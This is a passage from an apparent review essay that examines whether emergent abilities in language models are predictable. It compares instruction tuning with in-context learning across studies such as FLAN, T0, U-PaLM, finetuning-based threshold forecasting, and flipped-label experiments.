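These results are consistent with the mechanism claim, since a few examples seem able to replace tuning. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades two successive answers in a conversation. Base models with the URIAL prompt usually did worse than the developers' own tuned versions. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 out of 10 on the first answer and 5.04 on the second, while the tuned model scored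 8.96 and 9.03. Adding more examples initially improved the first answer, but the gains stopped somewhere between 10 and 30 examples.

A developer's tuned model has been trained on far more than three examples, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and tuning on the same data. With up to 50 examples, the two methods gave Mistral 7B first answers of about equal quality. For Llama 3.1, prompting gave better first answers with between 3 and 30 examples, and tuning needed about 2,000 to catch up. Tuning on single questions and answers also improved second answers, while adding such examples to the prompt made them worse. Two-turn examples in the prompt reversed some of that decline.

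Prompting thus seems to keep a model close to the form of its examples, while the effects of tuning seem to carry over to situations the tuning data did not include. This does not prove that the mechanisms differ, because the same process might behave differently with examples in its context. But comparing only the first answers, which were equal, would have understated the difference between the two methods.

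Zhao and colleagues also found that the examples contributed less to URIAL's success than they appeared to. Lin and colleagues had set the base model to pick the likeliest token every time and to avoid repeating itself. With those settings, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first answer without examples and 7.00 with them. A base model may seem unable to follow instructions partly because of how researchers sample its text.

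### Following instructions without examples or instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tuned Llama-2 7B on the LIMA answers with the instructions left blank, so the training could not teach the model which answer belongs to which instruction. A language model then compared its replies with those of a normally instruction-tuned model. The answer-only model won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality, and the untuned base model won 2.4%.

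The reason seems to be that the base model already connected instructions with suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues found that it gave a higher probability to the right answer than to a good answer to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model did. The base model's problem was that it gave even higher probability to text that was not an answer at all.

Even training data limited to one kind of task could teach a model to answer general requests. A model trained only on maths word problems won 23.7% of its comparisons, and one trained only on poems won 22.9%. Both answered most other requests normally instead of turning them into sums or verse. A model trained on chess games, however, replied to nearly everything with chess moves.

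Hewitt and colleagues then left the model's weights unchanged and wrote three rules that gradually raise the probability of stopping, discourage repetition, and change the probability of 15 words, such as "I" and "should". With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of its comparisons. This result is limited because many of the answers were still poor and most of the requests were for explanations and advice, not solutions to reasoning problems. Llama-2's pretraining data may also have included instructions, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the answer-only experiment with OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got almost the same win rate.

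These findings support the view that tuning often brings out what a base model already has. They fit less well with implicit in-context learning. The three rules contain nothing about any task, so they cannot perform the conversion that Lu and colleagues attribute to tuning, yet the model starts to follow instructions. A direct link between instructions and answers, learned in pretraining, would explain this without any implied examples. Lu and colleagues could reply that the same mechanism produces that link, but then the model would not learn the conversion from tuning.

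### Later comparisons of base and tuned models

Later studies have compared newer base and tuned models, though their designs differ from that of Bigoulaeva and colleagues. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts per question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. Without examples, the base version of Qwen3 14B solved 97.7% of the problems in GSM8K, the school maths collection on which base Llama-2 scored 0.7%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 20 attempts give a model a much better chance than one. Still, the Qwen3 result shows that this base model does not depend on examples to do school maths.

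The study concludes that examples help base models, but across five base models and two tests, examples raised five of the ten scores and lowered the other five. On medical calculations with one example, four of the five base models scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that whether base or instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models did better depended on the task. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", a task that resembles ordinary text, but the tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a sum. The base models could do the sum, since they gave the right number even after choosing the wrong verb. Here tuning seems to have helped the models use an ability they already had.

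Tuning can also raise accuracy by changing the style of a model's answers. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a base model that tended to give direct and sometimes wrong answers. After the researchers transferred only the stylistic part of a tuned model's behaviour to it, the model began by stating what it had to find, worked in steps, and was right more consistently. Such an improvement doesn't require a new ability to reason or implicit examples, because the model's opening words steer the rest of its answer.

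In other cases it is harder to tell whether the base model already had the ability. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and tuned versions on 94 tasks about how characteristics are distributed in a population. All the models did poorly, but tuning raised scores on several tasks from zero. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. If so, tuned models may be able to do some things that their base versions cannot, however many examples the prompt contains. The inference tests on Llama-2 may show such a case, but to establish this, researchers would have to show that a much wider range of prompts also fails to bring the ability out of the base model.

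## How instruction tuning lowers the model size at which tasks are solved

Researchers usually give the threshold of an emergent ability as a number of parameters or an amount of training computation, but neither threshold is fixed. Since 2021, several groups have taken models that were too small to do a task, trained them a little further without enlarging them, and found that they could then do it. Either the models already had the ability or the extra training supplied it. Implicit in-context learning fits the first explanation much better.

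### FLAN and T0

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether instruction tuning helps with kinds of task left out of the tuning. They sorted the 62 datasets of the FLAN collection into 12 clusters, such as translation and reading comprehension. They then tuned the 137-billion-parameter base version of LaMDA several times, each time leaving out the cluster they would test. The tuned model, also called FLAN, was given no examples and the best prompt wording they had for each dataset. It beat GPT-3 without examples on 20 of 25 datasets, and GPT-3 with examples on 10.

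A separate experiment in the FLAN paper tuned five models on seven clusters of tasks and tested them on three others. Tuning raised the average score of the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but lowered it for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The paper suggests that learning roughly 40 tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. Instruction tuning itself looked like an emergent technique, with a threshold somewhere between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters.

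Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) soon lowered that threshold. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, they tuned Google's T5 on a similar mixture and improved its scores on held-out tasks at 11 billion parameters and even at 3 billion. They point to two differences from FLAN. T5 had first been trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and their prompts were more varied, including one phrased as a website administrator asking whether to merge two posts. They did not test which difference mattered.

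Sanh and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets without examples in the prompt, although GPT-3 is 16 times as large. Part of this gap may come from GPT-3's sensitivity to wording. Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on one inference dataset. It scored 58.8% with the wording that Brown and colleagues had published, but its median score with the other nine was 53%, roughly chance.

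*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that instruction tuning has improved models with 77 million to 540 billion parameters, and that small tuned models can outscore larger untuned ones. That range includes Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, which Chung and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022. The losses seen in FLAN's smaller versions evidently don't apply to small models in general.

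### A threshold shift in numbers

Google's U-PaLM shows how far the model size needed to solve a task can fall without any instructions. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) briefly trained the PaLM base models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, further on the same data with a different objective. Half of the time, the model read the opening of a text as a whole, instead of from left to right, and then continued it. The rest of the time, it filled in gaps.

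The comparison covered 21 BIG-Bench tasks, always with five examples in the prompt. On most of them, PaLM's score stayed flat from 8 to 62 billion parameters and rose at 540 billion. On the task of picking out the odd metaphor, the extra training made almost no difference at the largest size, where PaLM scored 87.2% and U-PaLM 87.5%. But U-PaLM's score had already begun to rise at 62 billion parameters.

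| Smallest tested model whose score rises | Parameters | Training computation (in units of 10²¹ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 2,527.2 |
| U-PaLM | 62 billion | 298.7 |
| Ratio | 8.7 | 8.5 |

Training the 62-billion-parameter PaLM took 295.7 units of computation, and the extra training took 3 more, an increase of about 1%. Reaching the threshold by enlarging PaLM took over 2,200 units.

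The ratio of 8.7 is a rough guide because each series has only three sizes. PaLM's threshold could lie anywhere between 62 and 540 billion parameters, and U-PaLM's anywhere between 8 and 62 billion, so the true ratio could be anywhere from barely above 1 to 67.

On a yes-or-no task about following directions, such as "Turn right. Take 1 step", even the smallest U-PaLM beat the largest PaLM. This is a modest result, because the largest PaLM scored 55.3% and guessing would score about 50%. Tay and colleagues think U-PaLM did better because it can process all the directions at once.

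The prompts for both series contained the same number of examples, and the extra training included no new data. The in-context learning explanation could still hold if the new objective made the model better at using examples. But then the size at which a model uses examples well enough to solve a task would depend on how it was trained, so a forecast based on parameter count alone could be badly wrong.

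### Finetuning for a single task

FLAN and U-PaLM each compare a handful of sizes. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, located thresholds more precisely by using copies of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, saved at many points during training. The models had 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers measured each copy's progress by its loss, or average error in predicting text, which falls as a model grows or trains for longer. They described the score on a task with a simple formula:

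score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score of a model that cannot do the task, E is the loss below which scores rise above B, and A sets how steeply they rise. Suppose E is 2.0 for a prompt with examples and 2.2 after finetuning. A model with a loss of 2.1 would score B when prompted with examples and above B after finetuning.

Snell and colleagues found this pattern on the GSM8K maths problems and the MMLU exam. Tuning a model on questions of the same kind raised E, so weaker models crossed the threshold, and more tuning data raised E further. Models of different sizes but equal loss scored about the same before and after tuning, which suggests the number of parameters matters mainly through its effect on loss.

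Some of the gain in scores was trivial, because a tuned model can learn to score 2.6% on GSM8K without any arithmetic by always giving the most common answer in the training set. Snell and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to a higher floor, which their formula separates from a shift in the threshold.

Because the shift is regular, they could use it for forecasting. They modelled the threshold as E = k × (log D)^α + C, where D is the number of tuning examples and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. They fitted it using only the 3-billion-parameter models, whose prompted scores were near the floor, and then reduced D to the handful of examples in a prompt to predict the threshold for prompting. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. The method worked for models with up to 4.3 times more training computation on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K,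 but only about twice as much on the other two tasks.

This weakens one reason for calling these abilities unpredictable. When prompted scores stay flat as models grow, extrapolating them can't show when a task will be solved, but tuning can reveal differences between those models. The method has been checked only on models not much larger than those used to make the predictions. For APPS, a hard programming test on which the largest Llama 2 scored 0.16%, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Testing that prediction would require a much larger Llama 2.

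They also tried to move the threshold on MMLU by other means:

- Giving the model five examples instead of none had no meaningful effect on where scores began to rise.
- Prefix tuning, which puts a few trained artificial tokens before the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone, helped models that were already past the threshold but did not shift it.
- Low-rank finetuning, which allows only a very restricted change to the weights, shifted it about as far as full finetuning did.

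These results are some evidence against the mechanism claim, because if tuning only did what examples do, examples should have lowered the threshold too. However, the comparison covers only one exam and five examples, and Snell and colleagues note that hundreds or thousands might have a larger effect. The models had also been trained on the task they were tested on, which most users of instruction-tuned models cannot assume.

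### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Tuning may lower the threshold by revealing an ability, which means getting the model to use what the base model's weights already support. Or it may teach the ability by supplying something the weights lacked. Snell and colleagues leave open which explanation is right, and the same question arises for reinforcement learning. A single round of training can also do some of each.

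Holding out whole clusters of tasks rules out the most direct kind of teaching. When FLAN judged whether one sentence follows from another, its tuning data contained no questions of that type. The researchers had also removed the paraphrase datasets, because recognising a paraphrase is so similar. But they acknowledge that sorting tasks into clusters is partly subjective, and the model could still have learned something useful from reading comprehension, where it must check an answer against a passage. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that Llama-2 did better the closer its tuning tasks were to the test, which makes this kind of transfer a real possibility.

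The tasks on which tuning failed are some of the better evidence that it reveals abilities the model already has. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that ask for the end of a sentence or paragraph. A base model can treat such a task as ordinary text, so it has less to gain from learning to follow instructions. Instructions made T0 do worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Its median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompt. The model's weights were the same both times, so the lower score was not the limit of its ability.

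The FLAN researchers also tuned a model on the same inputs and answers without saying what the task was. It did much worse on held-out tasks than the model tuned with instructions. The model apparently needed to learn how instructions relate to tasks, in addition to practicing many tasks. Hewitt and colleagues later got a model to follow requests without training it on instructions, but they tested mostly open-ended requests, where it is easier to tell what kind of answer is wanted.

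T0's gains are harder to explain as merely learning to give an answer. Sanh and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers and took the highest as its choice, rather than scoring text it wrote. A base model tested this way cannot fail by writing another question, yet T0 did better than the untuned T5 on every held-out dataset in their main comparison. An unfamiliar prompt can still push a base model towards one option, such as "yes", so the comparison does not prove that T5 lacked the ability.

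If tuning only reveals abilities, a small amount should be enough, and more should soon stop helping. In the FLAN experiments, adding clusters raised the average score on held-out tasks almost every time, with no sign of levelling off at seven clusters. T0's scores also rose when Sanh and colleagues increased the number of tuning datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55. Snell and colleagues' thresholds kept moving as they added data. This looks more like teaching abilities than revealing them, although more varied tasks could also make a model better at recognising what an unfamiliar instruction asks for.

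Low-rank finetuning, however, suggests that the weaker models probably already had much of the knowledge needed for a 57-subject exam. In its most restricted form, it can change a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix through only 2,000 adjustable numbers, instead of a million. It would be surprising if so small a change held everything the exam requires. If so, the ability was latent in the weights, but the prompts Snell and colleagues tried could not bring it out, and testing with examples would have missed it.

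If the pretraining data contained test questions, tuning might make memorised answers easier to retrieve, which would look as if it had revealed an ability. The FLAN researchers found no evidence that overlap with the pretraining data had substantially affected their results, and Sanh and colleagues checked T5's pretraining data for leaks of the held-out tasks.

Such checks look for particular questions, but a model can also practise a kind of task in pretraining. Sanh and colleagues note that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which directly train a model to answer questions from memory. A "held out" task is absent from the tuning data but may still have appeared in pretraining.

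### Rare tasks in the training data

One way to test whether instruction tuning reveals an ability or teaches it is to insert a new task into the pretraining data and look inside the model for what the task requires. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), using the open language model OLMo at five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They added two artificial tasks to ordinary training text. In one, the model must compare two tokens' places in a hidden order. In the other, the tokens stand for numbers, and the model must add them and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number.

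Each task had 10,000 possible questions, half of which the researchers kept for testing. They varied how often each task appeared, from about 1,000 times per batch of training text to once every ten batches. When a task was rare, only the larger models learned it. These models also answered questions they had not seen, so they had learned more than a list of answers. On the addition task, a model learned the general rule only if it was large and the task was fairly common.

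Huang and colleagues explain this as competition between tasks for space in the network. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that a network with room for N features keeps the N most useful ones, where a feature's usefulness is its importance to a task multiplied by the frequency of that task. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that the importance of each task's features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The common task's features have a usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task, however long it trains. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

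Small models also forget what they learn from rare examples, because training on common tasks overwrites it before the next rare example appears. A larger model has already learned the common tasks, so training on them changes it less and it keeps what it learned from the rare examples. Consistent with this, OLMo models learned the comparison task less well when the same total number of examples came in widely spaced groups.

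Huang and colleagues looked inside the models for the features that the tasks need, such as a direction along which the tokens lie in order. Larger models represented these features more fully. Where a small model had failed to learn a task, tuning could reveal little, and further training would have had to teach the task. That may be quite feasible, since Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent in training could teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model, and a tuning dataset adds examples of the tasks it contains.

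Here, greater size produced an ability without examples in the prompt or instruction tuning. Lu and colleagues would not count it as emergent, because the models had trained on the task. But nobody has a full list of the tasks in web text, so a large model that answers a question with no examples in the prompt may have learned the task from rare pretraining examples that a smaller model failed to learn from. Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at extracting patterns from their pretraining data. The OLMo results support the more specific claim that small models never learn some patterns, so no prompt could elicit them.

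The evidence comes from two artificial tasks and models far smaller than today's largest. Huang and colleagues say their explanation complements others, such as the idea that larger models need fewer examples to learn. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a separate study, fits the idea of competition. It ranked about 100 tasks by when each model reached a score of 0.5 during training. The average rank correlation between models was 0.86, across several families and sizes from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Models seem to learn tasks in a similar order, and a larger model may simply learn more of them.

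The mixture of training data can affect a model's abilities even when size and loss stay the same. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pre-training for Language Adaptation*, studied models trained further on a new language. Including some English did not change how well a model predicted validation text, but abilities in the new language failed to emerge without it. The models trained without English also lost much of their in-context learning ability early on, as one would expect from Lu and colleagues' explanation. The finding is also a reason for caution about Snell and colleagues' method, because two models with equal loss may have different abilities.

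### Thresholds in newer models

For recent public models, instruction tuning often changes test scores only slightly. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a Polish-language benchmark, compares nine base models with their tuned versions. Eight of the tuned versions scored between 0.33 and 3.45 percentage points higher, and one version of Mistral 7B scored 1.77 lower. Llama 3 gained 3.45 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.82 at 70 billion, so the smaller model benefited more, unlike in the FLAN experiments. On the population questions in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, the tuned version scored at least as well overall as its base model in every family, though scores fell on a few individual tasks.

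Meanwhile, *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) found that open models were reaching the same performance with fewer and fewer parameters. In 2022, PaLM solved 54.9% of the school maths problems in GSM8K with 540 billion parameters and worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. In the 2026 comparison of base and tuned models, the base version of Qwen3 14B, which is nearly 40 times smaller, solved 97.7% without examples, though it had 20 attempts at each problem.

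Better training data and preparation for the tests probably each explain part of this. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that developers' use of their knowledge of evaluation tasks during training distorts both comparisons between models and claims about emergence. This practice is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves. But a small new model may outscore a large old one because it was trained more on that kind of question, and a plot of scores against size will not show that difference in training.

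## Does in-context learning itself appear only with scale?

If in-context learning explains why large models solve tasks that small ones fail, then large models must be better at in-context learning, and that difference also needs an explanation. Critics of Lu and colleagues have raised this relocation objection against the predictability claim, arguing that the theory moves the puzzle of emergence from individual tasks to in-context learning without solving it.

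### The objection and the reply

As an argument, the objection has four premises:

1. Large models solve some tasks that small ones cannot, and nobody could have predicted this from the small models' scores.
2. Large models solve those tasks through in-context learning, as Lu and colleagues maintain.
3. Small models lack the in-context learning that those tasks require.
4. Nobody could have predicted from the small models that larger ones would have it.

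It follows that in-context learning is itself an emergent ability. Any reason to worry about abilities that appear without warning would then apply to it and to whatever it makes possible.

Lu and colleagues accept that in-context learning is new in language models, and perhaps the only new thing. But they argue that its expressive power, roughly the range of tasks it can handle, seems to grow predictably with model size. An ability that small models have in a weaker form, and that improves predictably, would not be emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition.

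A later paper by Bonial and colleagues defends the same theory but makes this reply harder to maintain. They write that in-context learning becomes more powerful as models grow, until it reaches "a critical point" at which it can solve a specific task. Even a forecaster who could predict this growth would still have to know where that point lies for each task.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

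On average, examples helped larger GPT-3 models more, which seems to support Lu and colleagues. But examples can help a model in more than one way, and the average combines these effects.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones, and scores barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. If a prompt labelled an enthusiastic film review "negative", the model would still tend to label the next review correctly. The examples did need to show the possible labels, the kind of input text and the format. The models apparently used the examples to identify a task they had already learned.

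Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call this task recognition in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, and contrast it with task learning, in which a model learns a new link between inputs and labels from the examples. To separate the two, they tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of labels.

| Labels in the examples | What the model can rely on | Average accuracy as models grow |
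|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning | Rises |
| Random | Recognition only | Stays roughly flat |
| Correct, but renamed with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols | Learning only | Rises more steeply |

When Pan and colleagues renamed the labels, they also removed all wording that described the task. They randomly assigned the new names to the labels in each prompt, because even the label "0" had a negative association from pretraining.

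Small models could recognise tasks. With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing, and an OPT model of the same size about 5 points. Larger models did no better at this, and more examples did not help. When the labels were replaced with arbitrary names, small models gained little from extra examples, while the largest ones gained a lot. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with these names as with the normal labels.

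Small models already have task recognition, which counts against Lu and colleagues' premise that they lack in-context learning. But task recognition stays flat as models grow, so it cannot explain why large models solve more tasks. Task learning could explain it, but Pan and colleagues call task learning an emergent ability of large models, so the explanation would itself rely on an emergent ability.

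Pan and colleagues tested only classification tasks, though, and most were familiar ones such as judging sentiment or detecting abusive language. Huang and colleagues found that small models never learn some rare tasks in pretraining, so recognition of rarer tasks may well improve with size. Pan and colleagues also admit that what looks like learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern in the examples to a concept from pretraining. That would fit Bonial and colleagues' view that examples direct a model to patterns it already has, but it would not make the growth with size any easier to predict.

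### Flipped and meaningless labels

A harder test gives a model examples that contradict what it knows. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers at Google and two universities swapped the labels in the examples, marking every positive review "negative" and vice versa, but scored the answers against the ordinary labels. A model that followed the examples perfectly would therefore score 0%, and one that ignored them would score as well as usual.

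When every label in the examples was flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored against the correct labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. None of the four GPT-3 base models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell significantly below random guessing. The flipped examples could keep these models from using what they had learned in training without getting them to adopt the flipped labels.

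The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 further to follow instructions and has not published its size. Google's PaLM models are better evidence, since the three versions differ only in size. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with flipped labels. But the instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, never scored below chance, even at 540 billion parameters. So training as well as size affects whether a model overrides its prior knowledge.

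This result does not necessarily conflict with that of Min and colleagues, who used random labels rather than flipped ones. Random labels are a milder intervention because, when there are two options, about half of them are still correct. Pan and colleagues add that most of the earlier experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer and 16 examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models, measuring both their accuracy and the probabilities they gave to the labels, and found that flipping the labels usually made performance significantly worse. The labels in a prompt therefore affect even models much smaller than the largest PaLM.

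The Google researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that a model had to work out from the examples what each word stood for. The size at which PaLM managed this depended on the task:

- On sentiment, even small models beat guessing without many examples.
- On hate speech, scores rose sharply between 8 and 62 billion parameters.
- On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models stayed near guessing and the 540-billion-parameter model did much better.

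The inference task fits the 2022 definition closely. The examples were in the prompt at every model size, and the ability to use them appeared at 540 billion parameters. But the measurements are coarse. Three model sizes are too few to show the shape of a curve, and the researchers used only 100 test questions per dataset, which gives a standard error of about 5 points for a model that guesses between two options. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM could therefore have been slightly better than chance without the test detecting it.

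Instruction tuning lowers this threshold too. With meaningless labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the untuned PaLM of the same size by 9.6% and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter one. Task learning therefore does not begin at a fixed number of parameters, and neither do the other abilities that tuning gives smaller models.

### Patterns made of random tokens

Tests with reviews and sentences depend on both the use of examples and knowledge of language. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) removed most of the influence of that knowledge by building tasks from random sequences of tokens that cannot have appeared in the pretraining text. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2024 study by Lu and colleagues.

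In the simplest task, the prompt contains a random sequence, some unrelated tokens, and the start of the same sequence again, which the model has to complete. A harder version inserts different random tokens into the sequence each time it appears. In a third task, each example gives three or four tokens followed by the one in a certain position, as in "40 ids node -> ids; Tim crane yes -> crane", and the model has to apply the rule to a new list.

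| Pythia model (parameters) | Continue a repeated sequence | The same, with 10 random tokens inserted | Pick the first of four tokens | Pick the second of four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 160 million | 45.4% | 8.7% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| 410 million | 96.3% | 45.2% | 61.9% | 12.8% |
| 2.8 billion | 95.1% | 76.1% | 85.5% | 18.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 97.7% | 58.9% | 68.0% | 24.2% |
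| 12 billion | 98.4% | 70.7% | 77.8% | 22.4% |

The model has to name the exact token, so guessing would score close to zero. On the simplest task, the three smallest models scored 2.1%, 1.7% and 6.5%. From those scores alone, it would have been hard to predict the 96.3% reached at 410 million parameters. By that standard copying is emergent, though it emerges in models far smaller than those in the original dispute.

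Accuracy on the harder tasks does not follow a simple curve either. Models got better at picking the first token and at copying across the inserted tokens up to 2.8 billion parameters, then became less accurate at 6.9 billion. At picking the second token, the 6.9 billion model scored barely higher than the 21.5% reached at 1.4 billion. Extrapolating from the models up to 2.8 billion would have given wrong predictions for all three tasks.

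Niu and colleagues conclude that the more complex kinds of in-context learning develop gradually and predictably. Their main evidence is a word-translation task, with prompts such as "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog ->". Scores improved steadily with model size and rose throughout training. Copying, by contrast, appeared abruptly early in training, even when the researchers measured the probability of the right token instead of accuracy. They suspect that copying might look less abrupt if they had more saved versions of the models from that period.

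They fitted a curve to the translation scores, and the fit was good enough for them to call the trend predictable. Fitting a curve to existing results is easier than forecasting new ones, so a stronger test would fit the curve to the smaller models alone and compare its prediction with the largest model's score. Translation also depends on vocabulary learned in pretraining, so part of the smooth rise may come from larger models having learned more words.

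Models from 410 million parameters upwards copied sequences of common tokens more accurately than sequences of rare ones, and the gap was about the same regardless of size. It narrowed early in training and then stayed constant. This supports Bonial and colleagues' view that in-context learning remains tied to the training data, and suggests that larger models do not become better at every kind of pattern.

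### Whether a large model is necessary

Other researchers have looked for in-context learning in small models by simplifying the training data or by using data other than language. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) trained small models on text filtered to stay almost entirely within the vocabulary of child-directed speech, about 21,000 words, and tested them on questions filtered the same way. Without examples in the prompt, their 165-million-parameter model averaged 64% over eight tasks, compared with 62% for a Pythia model six times as large.

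The small model's lead comes from a single inference test, on which it scored 79% and the Pythia model 50%. On the other seven tasks, the Pythia model was slightly ahead, at about 63% to 62%. Even so, the small model, trained on simpler language, nearly matched a much larger one trained on ordinary text.

This result weakens the link between model size and the ability to answer without examples, which Muckatira and colleagues count as in-context learning, following the GPT-3 paper's broad usage. It does not show that small models can learn from examples in the prompt, which is in-context learning in the strict sense. On seven of the tasks, the same small model averaged 62% with no examples and 54% with four. Muckatira and colleagues conclude that few-shot learning probably needs larger models even when the language is simple.

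Models of other kinds of data provide better evidence on that point. In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 rules for transforming a string of eight bits, such as reversing it. They encoded the strings as DNA letters for a genome model and as coloured pixels for an image model. As a control, they shuffled the outputs among the examples, so that the prompt contained the same symbols but the examples no longer followed the rule.

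| Model | Parameters | Correct examples | Shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (language) | 14 billion | 30.0% | 16.1% |
| Evo2 (genomes) | 40 billion | 33.2% | 15.2% |
| NextTerm (integer sequences) | 440 million | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| TimesFM (time series) | 200 million | 32.6% | 14.0% |

The 200-million-parameter forecasting model clearly used the relation between inputs and outputs, so learning from examples does not require billions of parameters. Breslow and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these scores, because each model's training makes some of the rules easier than others. They also note that part of TimesFM's training data was synthetic, though as far as they know nobody designed it to teach in-context learning.

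Within a family, larger models usually benefited more from correct examples, but the trend was uneven. Qwen3 stopped improving at 8 billion parameters, and Evo2 did better at 7 billion than at 40 billion. A family of protein models peaked at 764 million parameters and then declined. A 50-million-parameter chess model showed no benefit, and a music model of the same size gained only about 1 point. Breslow and colleagues cannot tell whether the chess model lacked the ability or whether they failed to find the right prompt. They say they have no framework for predicting at what scale in-context learning emerges or which kinds of data produce it. This is a direct problem for the predictability claim, which assumes such predictions are possible.

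Training can matter as much as size in language models too. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. When the researchers adaptively combined the predictions of two small models, the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

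### A task with ten steps

Suppose, in favour of Lu and colleagues, that in-context learning improves smoothly with scale. Whether new abilities are then predictable depends on how success at a task varies with skill at in-context learning.

If a task requires ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right independently with probability r, it completes the task with probability r¹⁰. The table compares this task with a shorter and a longer one.

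| Reliability on each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 34% | 3% | 0.002% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 0.97 | 91% | 74% | 40% |

The per-step error rate falls steadily, to about a third of its previous value each time, from 30% to 10% to 3%. Yet success on the ten-step task goes from 3% to 35% to 74%. A forecaster who knows that the task has ten steps can predict success from the error rate. For example, if the next model's error rate drops to 1%, success will rise to about 90%.

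A forecaster who does not know the number of steps is much worse off. At a reliability of 0.70, the 10-step and 30-step tasks both look impossible, and a model would get every question wrong on a 20-question test of the 10-step task more than half the time. The forecaster could not tell from those scores that one task is about to become easy and the other is not. Knowing the reliability on each step would not help either, because it is the same for both tasks.

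Even a forecaster who knows the number of steps needs a precise estimate of per-step reliability, because small errors in that estimate compound over a long task. If the next model's reliability will be between 0.95 and 0.99, its success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90% on the 10-step task and from 21% to 74% on the 30-step task.

Real tasks are less tidy than this. Some steps are harder than others, a model may notice and correct a mistake, and a misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step. The number of steps may also depend on the model's method. This makes it harder for a forecaster to know what a task demands.

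### Measuring progress before success

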